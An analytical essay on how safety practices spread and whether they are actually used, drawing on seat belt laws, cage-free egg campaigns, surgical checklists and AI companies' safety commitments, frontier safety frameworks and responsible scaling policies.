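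New York's law, the first state law to make adults wear seat belts, took effect in December 1984. Surveys put belt use at 16 percent in October 1984 and 57 percent in January 1985, when fines began, though it slipped later that year. By 1987 about thirty states had laws, and belt use in the 19 cities had reached 42 percent.

Carmakers lobbied for these laws. In 1984 the federal government had said it would require airbags or automatic belts in new cars unless states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Like Arizona's egg producer, a company may support a law only because it dislikes the alternative more.

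How police enforced the laws also mattered. Under a "primary" law, an officer can stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Under a "secondary" law, the officer needs another reason for the stop. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, compared states before and after they passed belt laws and estimated that primary laws raised belt use by about 22 percentage points and secondary laws by about 11. A 2001 review by Tho Bella Dinh-Zarr and colleagues reported a much larger median rise of 33 points. Many of the studies it covered were simple before-and-after comparisons, which also include the effects of publicity and the general trend in belt use, so the lower estimates are probably closer to the laws' own effect.

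Enforcement has to continue. When police in Elmira, New York, ran a well-publicised campaign in 1985, seat belt use rose from 49 to 77 percent, but four months later it had dropped to 66.

By 2024 national seat belt use was 91 percent. New Hampshire has no belt law for adults, yet in recent years about three-quarters of people there have worn belts. Habit, warning chimes and the example of neighbouring states must therefore explain a good deal of the long-term rise. But New Hampshire remains well below the national average, which suggests that laws also get people to wear belts when nothing else has persuaded them.

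About 9 percent of Americans don't wear seat belts, but they make up about half of the people killed in cars and light trucks. That makes an unbelted person roughly ten times as likely to be killed as a belted one. Belts cut the risk of death in the front seat by about 45 percent, which by itself would make an unbelted person only about 1.8 times as likely to be killed. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from how, when and where these people drive, though surveys of belt use take place in daylight and may miss some unbelted people at night. If the same is true of companies, the last few to adopt a safety practice may be the ones that need it most.

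### Choosing between a campaign, a code and a law

Campaigns work best when the measure is cheap. Karnofsky says the egg campaign succeeded only because companies could help animals noticeably at little cost. If a practice would make a company lose its lead over competitors, a few days of bad publicity are unlikely to change its mind. A law can impose a larger cost because competitors must bear it too, but companies will fight harder to stop the law. Route Fifty's *Cage-Free-Egg Laws Spur Cage Match Between States* (2018) put the cost of conversion at about $40 a bird for egg producers outside the states with bans.

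All three tools depend on someone noticing a breach. A police officer can see an unfastened belt through the window, and a campaigner can find caged eggs on a supermarket shelf. But nobody can tell which eggs went into a biscuit by looking at it, so campaigners rely on what food manufacturers report. A law can make companies disclose what they do. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because a separate law had forced chemical plants to report their emissions. When breaches are hard to see, campaigners may do better to ask for a disclosure law before arguing about the practice.

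The number of holdouts also matters. Campaigners can visit a dozen well-known companies in turn, but they couldn't have visited every driver in New York. They also have little influence over a company that sells only to other businesses and has no public image to protect. An industry code suits a small group of companies that depend on each other's reputations. The industry must be able to punish members who break the code, for example by expelling them or telling their customers, and it can't use the code to bind companies that never join.

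The hardest cases are those where a single holdout can greatly increase the risk to everyone. If nine of ten grocers stop selling caged eggs, they secure nine-tenths of the benefit, at least while their customers stay with them. But suppose that each of ten laboratories has a 2 percent chance a year of letting a dangerous virus escape, and that a practice cuts this to 0.2 percent. If all ten adopt it, the chance of at least one escape is about 2 percent a year. If one refuses, the chance nearly doubles, to about 3.8 percent.

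Holdouts are an even bigger problem when people who want to cause harm can choose which company to use. If nine AI developers block requests for help with biological weapons and a tenth, equally capable, does not, a determined attacker will use the tenth. The nine filters still stop careless or impatient people, but most of the protection against serious attackers depends on the last company. Persuading 90 percent of companies would be a great success for a hen welfare campaign, but here it would still leave determined attackers a company to use. Only a law with real penalties is likely to be enough, and it has to apply wherever the holdout is. If the holdout is in another country, that means an international agreement or some control over what the holdout needs to buy.

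### Fixing a practice in law too early

A law passed too soon can make everyone adopt the wrong version of a practice. In 2012 the Humane Society of the United States had given up hope of getting rid of cages, so it backed a federal bill to move the egg industry to larger "enriched" ones. The bill failed because pork producers feared that any law on farm animals would set a precedent. Three years later, companies began pledging to abolish cages. If the bill had passed, egg producers would have spent heavily on new cages and would have had a strong argument against replacing them.

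Massachusetts set its space requirement for hens in law too early. In 2016 its voters approved a rule requiring 1.5 square feet of floor space per hen, according to the Animal Legal Defense Fund's *Michigan Becomes Latest State to Ban Eggs from Caged Hens*. The next year the egg industry's trade group settled on one square foot in its cage-free guidelines. Other states copied that figure, and producers built their barns to match. In December 2021, days before the Massachusetts rule was due to take effect, the legislature feared an egg shortage and reduced the requirement to one square foot for barns with several levels.

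One way to avoid this is to put the aim in the law and let an agency set the details, which it can revise more easily. But the law has to give the agency clear authority. After Arizona's cage-free bill failed, the state's Department of Agriculture imposed the requirement by regulation, under its general power over poultry farming. In November 2026 a judge struck the regulation down, ruling that the legislature had never specifically authorised such a rule.

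The risk of acting too early is greater in AI, because a test written for this year's models may be useless for next year's. If a law required that specific test, companies would have to keep running it, and staff would have less time for a better one. Lawmakers can instead require each developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, as some American states now do. However, a company can then write itself an easy policy.

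Waiting can also do harm. Most American drivers were still not wearing seat belts in 1983, about fifteen years after belts became compulsory equipment, and many died in crashes they would have survived with a belt on. It was already clear by then that belts worked. A practice is probably ready for a law when several organisations have used it long enough to know what it costs and which parts matter, and when the remaining holdouts can't give a good reason for refusing. If one holdout could cause a catastrophe, it makes sense to legislate sooner and set a date in the law for revising it.

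## Checking that an adopted practice is used and works

A law, a code or a campaign can get a whole industry to adopt a practice, but people still have to use it, and it has to work. Paper adoption, which sociologists call decoupling, means announcing or documenting a practice without changing daily work. Outsiders have trouble detecting it because they mostly see the policy. It can also be hard to tell how well a widely adopted practice works. Hospitals around the world took up the surgical safety checklist within a few years, for example, but researchers still disagree about how much good it did.

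### Eight hospitals try a checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team goes through them aloud in three stages: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items confirm basic facts, such as the patient's identity and whether staff have given antibiotics. Others make people talk to each other. For instance, everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon describes what might go wrong.

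Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist at eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before it was introduced and 3,955 after. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, or from roughly 56 deaths to 32. Major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 percent.

The researchers also recorded whether teams took six basic precautions, such as using a pulse oximeter and counting the sponges after the operation. Teams took all six with 34.2 percent of patients before the checklist was introduced and 56.7 percent afterwards. Even in a trial with a local leader and a full-time data collector at each hospital, teams still missed at least one precaution with more than four patients in ten.

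At one hospital in a poorer country, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30 to 96 percent, and wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 percent. The checklist is a plausible cause of both changes. At a hospital in a richer country, staff were already taking all six precautions with 94 percent of patients, and that figure didn't change, but complications still fell from 11.6 to 7.0 percent. The checklist may have prevented complications by improving teamwork, or something else may have caused the drop.

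The study had no control group, so it cannot separate these explanations. Staff also knew that researchers were studying them, which can improve people's work for a while. An observer in the room made no difference to the results, but that only partly rules out this effect, because the teams without an observer also knew about the study.

### Ontario's hospitals report near-total use

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist, which made the checklist compulsory in practice. Hospitals reported using it in 92 percent of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98 percent from then on. A nurse in the same operating theatre often decided whether the team had completed the checklist.

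*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared operations at each hospital in two three-month periods, one ending three months before the hospital introduced its checklist and the other starting three months after.

| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients or procedures | 3,733 | 3,955 | 109,341 | 106,370 |
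| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |
| Evidence of use | All six precautions taken with 34.2% of patients | All six taken with 56.7% | None | Hospitals' own reports, 98% or more |

Ontario's falls in deaths and complications were not statistically significant. None of the 101 hospitals had a significant change in deaths. After adopting the checklist, six had significantly fewer complications and three had significantly more. By chance alone, about five would have a significant change in one direction or the other. If only the six that improved had published their results, the checklist would have appeared to work.

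The study could rule out a large benefit but not a small one. Its margin of error for the odds of death ran from a 20 percent reduction to a 3 percent increase. If the small fall in deaths was real and lasted, it would mean about 250 fewer deaths a year in Ontario. But to detect a fall of that size reliably, a study would need about 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as this one had.

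### The dispute over Ontario

Many experts blamed the hospitals rather than the checklist. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes an editorial by Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety research, who thought surgery had probably not become safer because the checklist "was not actually used". The surgeon Atul Gawande, who led the eight-hospital study, compared Ontario to a drug trial in which nobody checks whether the patients took the drug. He reported that British hospitals had also claimed almost universal use, but observers saw staff follow the critical steps in only 9 percent of cases.

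Gawande's further claim that Ontario's programme had involved no team training is too strong, since 97 of the 101 hospitals told Urbach and colleagues that they had used some kind of educational programme or special effort. But the province had not required formal team training, and nobody recorded how good the hospitals' own efforts were.

In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues replied that few critics had considered the simplest explanation, that the checklist does less than the early studies suggested. Halving deaths would be more than its items could achieve together, and Canadian hospitals had already required several of them for years. The critics' argument has the same weakness as the claim that ideas fail for lack of a champion, because anyone can explain away a disappointing result by saying that people didn't really use the practice.

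Deaths in Ontario fell by about 8 percent, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the checklist has a small effect or teams often failed to use it properly. Deaths would fall by about 8 percent if the checklist cut them by a third when used properly and teams used it properly in a quarter of operations. They would fall by the same amount if every team used it properly and it cut deaths by only 8 percent. Somebody would have had to watch the operations to tell the two cases apart.

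Comparing patients who got the full checklist with those who didn't can mislead, because staff are most likely to skip a checklist in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger. Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff completed the whole checklist in only 39 percent of operations. The odds of death for those patients were 77 percent lower than before the hospital introduced the checklist, while other patients did no better. Much of this difference probably reflects which patients got the full checklist.

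### Programmes with more support

Later programmes that gave hospitals more help reported better results. In South Carolina, organisers invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary twelve-step programme, according to Harvard's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post-surgical deaths*. *Mortality Trends After a Voluntary Checklist-based Surgical Safety Collaborative* (2017) compares the 14 hospitals that finished the programme with 44 others. Between 2010 and 2013, the death rate after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38 to 2.84 percent in the hospitals that finished and rose from 3.50 to 3.71 percent in the others. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, but hospitals able to finish the programme may also have been improving in other ways.

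Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. Staff tracked how often each operating theatre used it and put charts of the results on the wall. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues report that 0.46 percent of surgical patients died in hospital in 2014, and estimate that 0.72 percent would have died if the trend before 2008 had continued. Death rates among patients who had no operation did not improve, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. However, the programme also worked on preventing wound infections and blood clots, and the researchers did not assess how well teams used the checklist.

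These results come largely from the checklist's supporters. Haynes and Gawande are co-authors of the Scottish study, and Gawande's research centre helped run the South Carolina programme. *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* (2017) pools 11 studies covering 453,292 patients and finds that the odds of death were 25 percent lower with a checklist. It also notes that hospitals that routinely use checklists may provide better care in general.

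In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published firmer evidence from a randomised trial. They randomly chose the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent. Deaths fell from 1.6 to 1.0 percent, but the trial was too small for that difference to be statistically significant.

The checklist probably prevents complications when teams use it, though it is unlikely to halve deaths in rich countries' hospitals. Nobody can now say how much of Ontario's disappointing result came from poor use. An organisation's own report of 98 percent use is weak evidence of proper use, since both sides of the dispute could accept that figure and still disagree about whether anyone had used the checklist properly.

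### Why late adopters may gain less

In the early 1990s, many American hospitals adopted total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of errors and waste. In *Customization or Conformity?* (1997), James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied how more than 2,700 hospitals had adopted it. They combined a survey of what each hospital's programme contained with records of the hospital's performance.

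Early adopters tended to fit the methods to their own problems and became more efficient. Later adopters tended to copy the version that had become standard. They gained less in efficiency but more in legitimacy, meaning that outsiders saw them as properly run. Tolbert and Zucker had drawn a similar conclusion about American cities that adopted civil service reform late, but Westphal and his colleagues could also study what organisations did after adopting.

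Their explanation is that an early adopter gets no credit for following a practice that few people have heard of, so it has little reason to bother unless the practice solves a problem. Once everyone expects the practice, an organisation can earn approval just by having it, and the easiest way to do that is to copy the recognised form. Status and legal requirements can therefore spread a practice quickly while making it more likely that organisations will adopt it only on paper.

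A less cynical explanation is that the hospitals with the most to gain may have adopted first, so later ones would have gained less however sincerely they tried. Urbach and colleagues checked whether Ontario hospitals that started using the checklist earlier benefited more, and found no sign of it. But this is only a small test, because all the hospitals started within 27 months of each other, and more than a third started in the same month.

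Adapting a practice also doesn't prove that an organisation is committed to it. A hospital might rewrite a checklist to fit eye surgery or to remove a question that surgeons find annoying, so an observer should ask the reason for each change.

### What AI companies promised the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. The government set up no system to check whether the companies kept these commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to assess whether they did.

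They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses outside testers to attack its models. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately. They agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team discussed the rest.

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83 percent). Apple scored lowest, with four (13 percent), though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent.

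Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92 percent. That average is inflated because companies that made no models for generating sound or images got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 percent, which was still higher than the average for any other commitment. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the files that anyone would need to run a stolen copy of a model. The average there was 17 percent, and eleven companies scored zero.

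A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Companies have good reasons to keep some security measures secret, and they had not promised to publish proof, apart from the promise to report on their models. A company could also earn a point by describing something that its staff rarely did. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect.

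The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed two months later. This resembles the pattern among the American hospitals, but the signings were only two months apart, and the groups differed in other ways. The first group included most of the leading developers. Several companies in the second, such as Salesforce and Palantir, mainly build products for businesses, so promises to protect the weights of powerful models were less relevant to them.

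The audit also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. Every company reported what its models can do, but they might have done this anyway because it advertises their products. To measure the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what each company was doing before it signed and compare the companies that signed with similar ones that never did.

### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

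SaferAI, a French non-profit, has examined AI developers' published policies on catastrophic risks, known as frontier safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets a score from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, and a firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

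The median score was 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and Cohere scored lowest with 8. The standard was deliberately demanding, so a company with a low score may still take some precautions.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if, for each criterion, it copied the best practice that any of the twelve had written down. Suppose one company scores 80 percent for its risk committee and 10 percent for publishing test results, while another scores 20 and 70. Each averages 45 percent, but a third company that copied the first's risk committee and the second's approach to publishing test results would average 75. Across all 65 criteria, the combined score was 54 percent, three times the companies' median score.

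In the table below, the third column of figures shows how much a typical company could improve by copying its peers, and the last column shows the part of the full score that no company has reached.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined | Gain from copying peers | Reached by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% | 55 points | 25 points |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% | 33 points | 46 points |
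| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | 31 points | 53 points |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | 22 points | 61 points |
| Overall | 18% | 54% | 36 points | 46 points |

The gap between 18 and 54 percent suggests that companies are failing to adopt existing practices, because at least one company has already put each one in writing. The case for this is strongest in governance, which covers questions such as who can stop a release and who checks that decision. Banks and nuclear plants have had risk committees and internal auditors for decades, so nobody needs to invent them for AI. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit.

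Copying peers would help much less with analysing risks. Even the combined score for risk analysis is only 39 percent, and Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet. No company states how likely a severe harm would have to be before it became unacceptable, and the likelihood of an accident that has never happened is hard to estimate.

However, the last column of the table also includes some known practices that none of the companies has adopted. For example, all twelve scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. A company could make that promise without any new science if it were willing to accept bad publicity.

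The combined score may also be too generous. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five developers with the most capable models. A company whose models are less dangerous can make a strict promise more easily, because it may never have to keep it. For example, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 percent for its management risk committee, while most companies scored zero. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which is another reason for caution.

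All of these scores measure documents, so a company could score well while ignoring an excellent policy, or score badly because its policy is vague even though its staff are careful. Stelling and colleagues cite a promise that xAI broke. Its framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released its Grok 4 model in 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them.

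### Promises that become weaker

A company can keep its framework but weaken parts of it. Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and each new version was weaker in several places.

In a draft safety policy in February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. In the final version, in August, it said only that it might give such experts unredacted versions of its publications. It also weakened a promise to notify the police immediately in some emergencies, saying instead that it may do so. The draft had set specific limits for dangerous abilities. Grok 4, released in July, exceeded the limits on hacking, and the August version omitted those limits.

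Google DeepMind's second framework named the internal councils that would review decisions, but its third referred only to an "appropriate governance function". The second version set one warning level at AI that doubled the pace of AI research, and the third changed this to AI "substantially accelerating" it. The third version also allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with the risk that competitors' models already posed.

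Neither company explained these changes clearly. Some of them may have been sensible, since a first attempt at a threshold can easily be wrong, and a company may tighten its internal rules while simplifying the public ones. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own, it did publish its reasons. This let outsiders dispute its reasoning, though the commitment was still weaker.

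Clauses about competitors deserve particular attention because, if one company lowers its standard, they may let others lower theirs without breaking any rule. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had rules that allowed for what other companies were doing. Practices can spread because each adopter makes the next one more willing, and companies can abandon them in the same way.

### How an observer can tell

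The most useful check is to watch the work, which need not take long. If a hospital uses its checklist in 98 percent of operations, someone who watches 20 chosen at random has less than a 1 percent chance of seeing three or more done without it. The observer, not the hospital, has to choose the operations, preferably without warning. In an AI company, the equivalent is to pick a few recent releases and ask for the original, dated test results to see whether the tests finished before the decision to release.

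Watching people work shows whether they use a practice, but not whether it works. Testing that requires comparing how much harm occurs with and without the practice. If some adopters haven't started yet, organisers can choose their starting order at random, as Haugen and colleagues did in Norway.

| What to ask for | What genuine use looks like | What paper adoption looks like |
|---|---|---|
| A sample of cases that the observer picks | Staff did the steps in order and at the right time, with a few honest gaps | Records are perfect, but staff filled them in afterwards |
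| Problems the practice has caught | Specific examples, and what changed as a result | No examples, or only trivial ones |
| A decision it delayed or reversed | A date, a cost and the name of whoever decided | Every case passed |
| An explanation from the people who do the work | They know what each step is for and can say which ones are a nuisance | They repeat the policy or have never read it |
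| The budget and the person responsible | Paid time, and the power to stop the work | An extra duty for someone with a full-time job |
| Earlier versions of the policy | Each change has a reason and a date | "Will" has become "may", and nobody explains why |
| Results compared with a similar group | Less harm than where the practice is not in use | Only a count of how many have adopted it |

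## How AI safety frameworks spread from one company to the law

In September 2023 one AI company had a frontier safety framework. By December 2025 twelve did, and in January 2026 a California law began requiring the largest developers to have one. Few of the practices described so far have spread as quickly. But the boldest promise in the first framework, to stop making models more capable if the safeguards weren't ready, has fared much worse than the rest.

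### The proposal

The idea of a "responsible scaling policy" came largely from outside the AI companies. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed it in 2023, when it was still called ARC Evals. Karnofsky, who did not yet work at Anthropic, helped. "Scaling" is the industry's word for making models more capable. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) explains that in such a policy, a developer states what level of capability it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve.

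METR's main example was a model that could guide an amateur through building a biological weapon. The developer would have to make sure that no user could get that help and that nobody could steal the model. If it couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to stop developing further models with the same ability.

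METR wanted a policy that people could accept whether or not they expected a catastrophe. People who expected one would get a pause in development if tests found danger, while the others would expect the tests to find nothing and the work to continue. Both groups would have to trust the tests, and METR warned that nobody yet knew how to build tests that gave early warning without constant false alarms.

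METR also predicted how the practice would spread. It hoped that within a few months more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies, and governments would later draw on the companies' experience and hire some of the people who had gained it. METR did not expect voluntary policies to be enough. After complaints from readers, it edited the page that October to make clear that they were no substitute for regulation.

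Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's public explanation.

### How the policy worked inside Anthropic

Anthropic built its policy from if-then commitments. If a model could do a specified dangerous thing, the company would have certain safeguards in place before releasing it. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), ASL-3 applied to any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons of mass destruction.

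Anthropic also committed to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless its tests showed that the model was comfortably below it. This rule mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic first switched on the ASL-3 safeguards. According to Karnofsky, the company had not shown that the risk of weapons misuse was high, but it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The safeguards included its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters whose overhead later fell sharply.

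An if-then commitment changes who inside the company wants the safeguard. Suppose a new model would earn $20 million a week, and its filter needs ten engineers from other teams for a month. Without the commitment, those teams' managers can refuse because they have their own deadlines. With it, the model can't launch until the filter is ready, and each week of delay costs the company $20 million, so the people who want to launch the model will ask for the engineers.

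Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, and he describes it as needing the cooperation of many people. Engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, and decided who deserved an exemption. Partner companies that sold access to Anthropic's models had to run the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities or their own opinions about what was dangerous. A senior official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, could point all of them to the same published goal.

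Karnofsky thinks the policy's force came mostly from this shared goal and the embarrassment of missing it, rather than from the threat of a pause. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. When someone later proposed relaxing a filter, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky thinks Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without its if-then policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth all the effort. But he helped design the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) note in *International AI Safety Report* that OpenAI and Google DeepMind also added safeguards when they couldn't rule out that new models would help people make biological weapons. This fits Karnofsky's account,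 since all three companies had if-then policies. But all three also had worrying test results, which might have been enough to prompt the safeguards without a policy. A developer with an equally capable model and no such policy would make a better comparison.

The policy was less successful at improving security. Some staff thought ASL-3 meant protecting models even from skilled employees with authorised access, while others thought it meant much less. Karnofsky now considers the first aim unrealistic in the time available and the second not very ambitious. He also worries that the effort to prevent model theft distracted from many small, dull security improvements. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious but achievable.

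### Imitation or a common cause

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" and believes it did. Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, but OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Other events in the same period could have prompted those frameworks.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
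| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its policy, and METR explains the idea a week later. The British government asks leading companies for their safety policies |
| October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it will write a policy on catastrophic risks. Six companies publish their answers to the British request |
| December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework. Days later, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul pledge to publish frameworks |
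| February 2025 | Governments and companies meet at a summit in Paris. Google DeepMind publishes a second version, and xAI publishes a draft |
| December 2025 | METR counts twelve companies with frameworks |

The most obvious common cause is the British request, which Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, sent before an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists the nine subjects the request covered, beginning with "responsible capability scaling". *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, also from the UK Government, says this meant companies would decide in advance which risks to monitor and at what level of danger they would slow down or pause. That is close to METR's idea, and METR noted at the time that both Donelan and a state senator in California were already discussing responsible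 scaling.

When OpenAI announced the team that would write its policy, in October 2023, it linked the work to the British summit and to the commitments it had made to the White House. It didn't mention Anthropic. The announcement is the only direct evidence of OpenAI's motives, but it doesn't rule out imitation, because a company may prefer not to credit a rival.

Even Anthropic drew on shared sources. Its 2025 policy credits METR and policy proposals from the British, European and American governments. Google DeepMind seems to have used both shared sources and other companies' policies. A footnote in the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* links to the British government's paper, METR, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies. This shows what the company had read by 2026, though not what made it act in 2024.

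The dates show that Anthropic can't have copied OpenAI's framework, which didn't exist yet, but either company could have been responding to METR or to a government. A more useful test for a common cause, described earlier, is to compare companies that received the same request at the same time. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all published answers to the British government on 27 October 2023. Yet METR's first comparison of frameworks, in August 2024, covered only three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The request alone was therefore not enough to make a company write a full framework. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which quickly followed Anthropic, were its closest competitors, as one would expect if they were imitating it. But they were also the companies most likely to build a dangerous model soon, so they had their own reason to write a framework.

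The Seoul pledge probably mattered more for later adopters. OpenAI said at the summit that the commitments matched steps it had already taken, but companies without a framework now had to write one by the next summit, in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that more than half of the twelve frameworks dated from 2025.

METR and Anthropic probably supplied much of the content, and governments and summits set the deadlines. Four more companies signed the pledge after the summit, bringing the total to twenty, but METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) implies that at least eight of the twenty still had no published framework a year and a half later.

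### The promise to pause

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, Anthropic described its commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable feature of its policy. If its models' capabilities grew faster than it could meet its own safety standards, the company would stop scaling, delay releasing new models, or both.

On paper, commitments to halt spread almost as widely as the rest of the framework. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting a release and eight had conditions for halting development. Only Cohere's had neither. But several companies also included exceptions that would let them continue. METR's original proposal had suggested one for a careful developer that had tried everything else while less careful rivals were creating unacceptable risks. That developer could continue, but it would have to tell its staff, its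 board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund trace how Anthropic widened the exception to its promise to pause. The first version of the policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise was absolute.

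OpenAI also loosened its rules. Under its first framework, the company would release only models that it rated medium risk or lower after adding safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). It would stop developing any model whose risk it couldn't bring below "critical". In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, according to Fortune (2025). It would even consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar.

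### Anthropic drops the pause

Anthropic replaced its policy on 24 February 2026. It kept its existing safeguards but changed what it promised to do about more dangerous models.

| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall short | Don't train or release the model, with an exception for what rivals do | No general promise to pause |
| Safeguards against weapons misuse by people with basic training | ASL-3 | ASL-3 or better, whatever rivals do |
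| Security strong enough to stop theft by governments | Required once AI could dramatically speed up AI research | Recommended for the whole industry |
| An AI that can replace a junior Anthropic researcher | Triggers stronger security and a written case that the risks are acceptable | No longer a threshold |
| Plans for future safeguards | Set by the thresholds | A "roadmap" of public goals that don't bind the company |
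| Reports on overall risk | None required | Every three to six months |

Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be much vaguer than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were also ambiguous, and the company has more powerful models by the time such trials finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the evidence was too uncertain to persuade many people.

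The company also said that the American government had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, and that no company could meet the highest standards alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible".

The most important reason, given in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is the familiar worry that careful developers fall behind. Anthropic added that a developer that paused alone would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe than if nobody had paused. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen.

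### Karnofsky's defence

Karnofsky led the work on the new version and had been pushing for the change since February 2025. He says he had wanted policies that would make companies work harder on safeguards, give regulators something to build on, and help people agree about the risks, and that a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals. He accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself to pause, and takes much of the responsibility for the change.

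Karnofsky's most interesting argument is that the promise was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have to stop work for years, so staff felt enormous pressure to conclude that the model hadn't. Karnofsky doesn't think they made any unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure. The higher standards had also stopped motivating people. ASL-3 had been hard but possible, whereas the next level seemed so far out of reach that staff could only try long shots or make small improvements.

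He also repeats his argument that some rivals would welcome a pause at Anthropic. He doesn't expect a pause to alarm governments, because the company couldn't yet prove that its models were dangerous and would seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks it could be right for Anthropic to pause on its own in some future situation, but says he can't define that situation well enough to make a promise about it.

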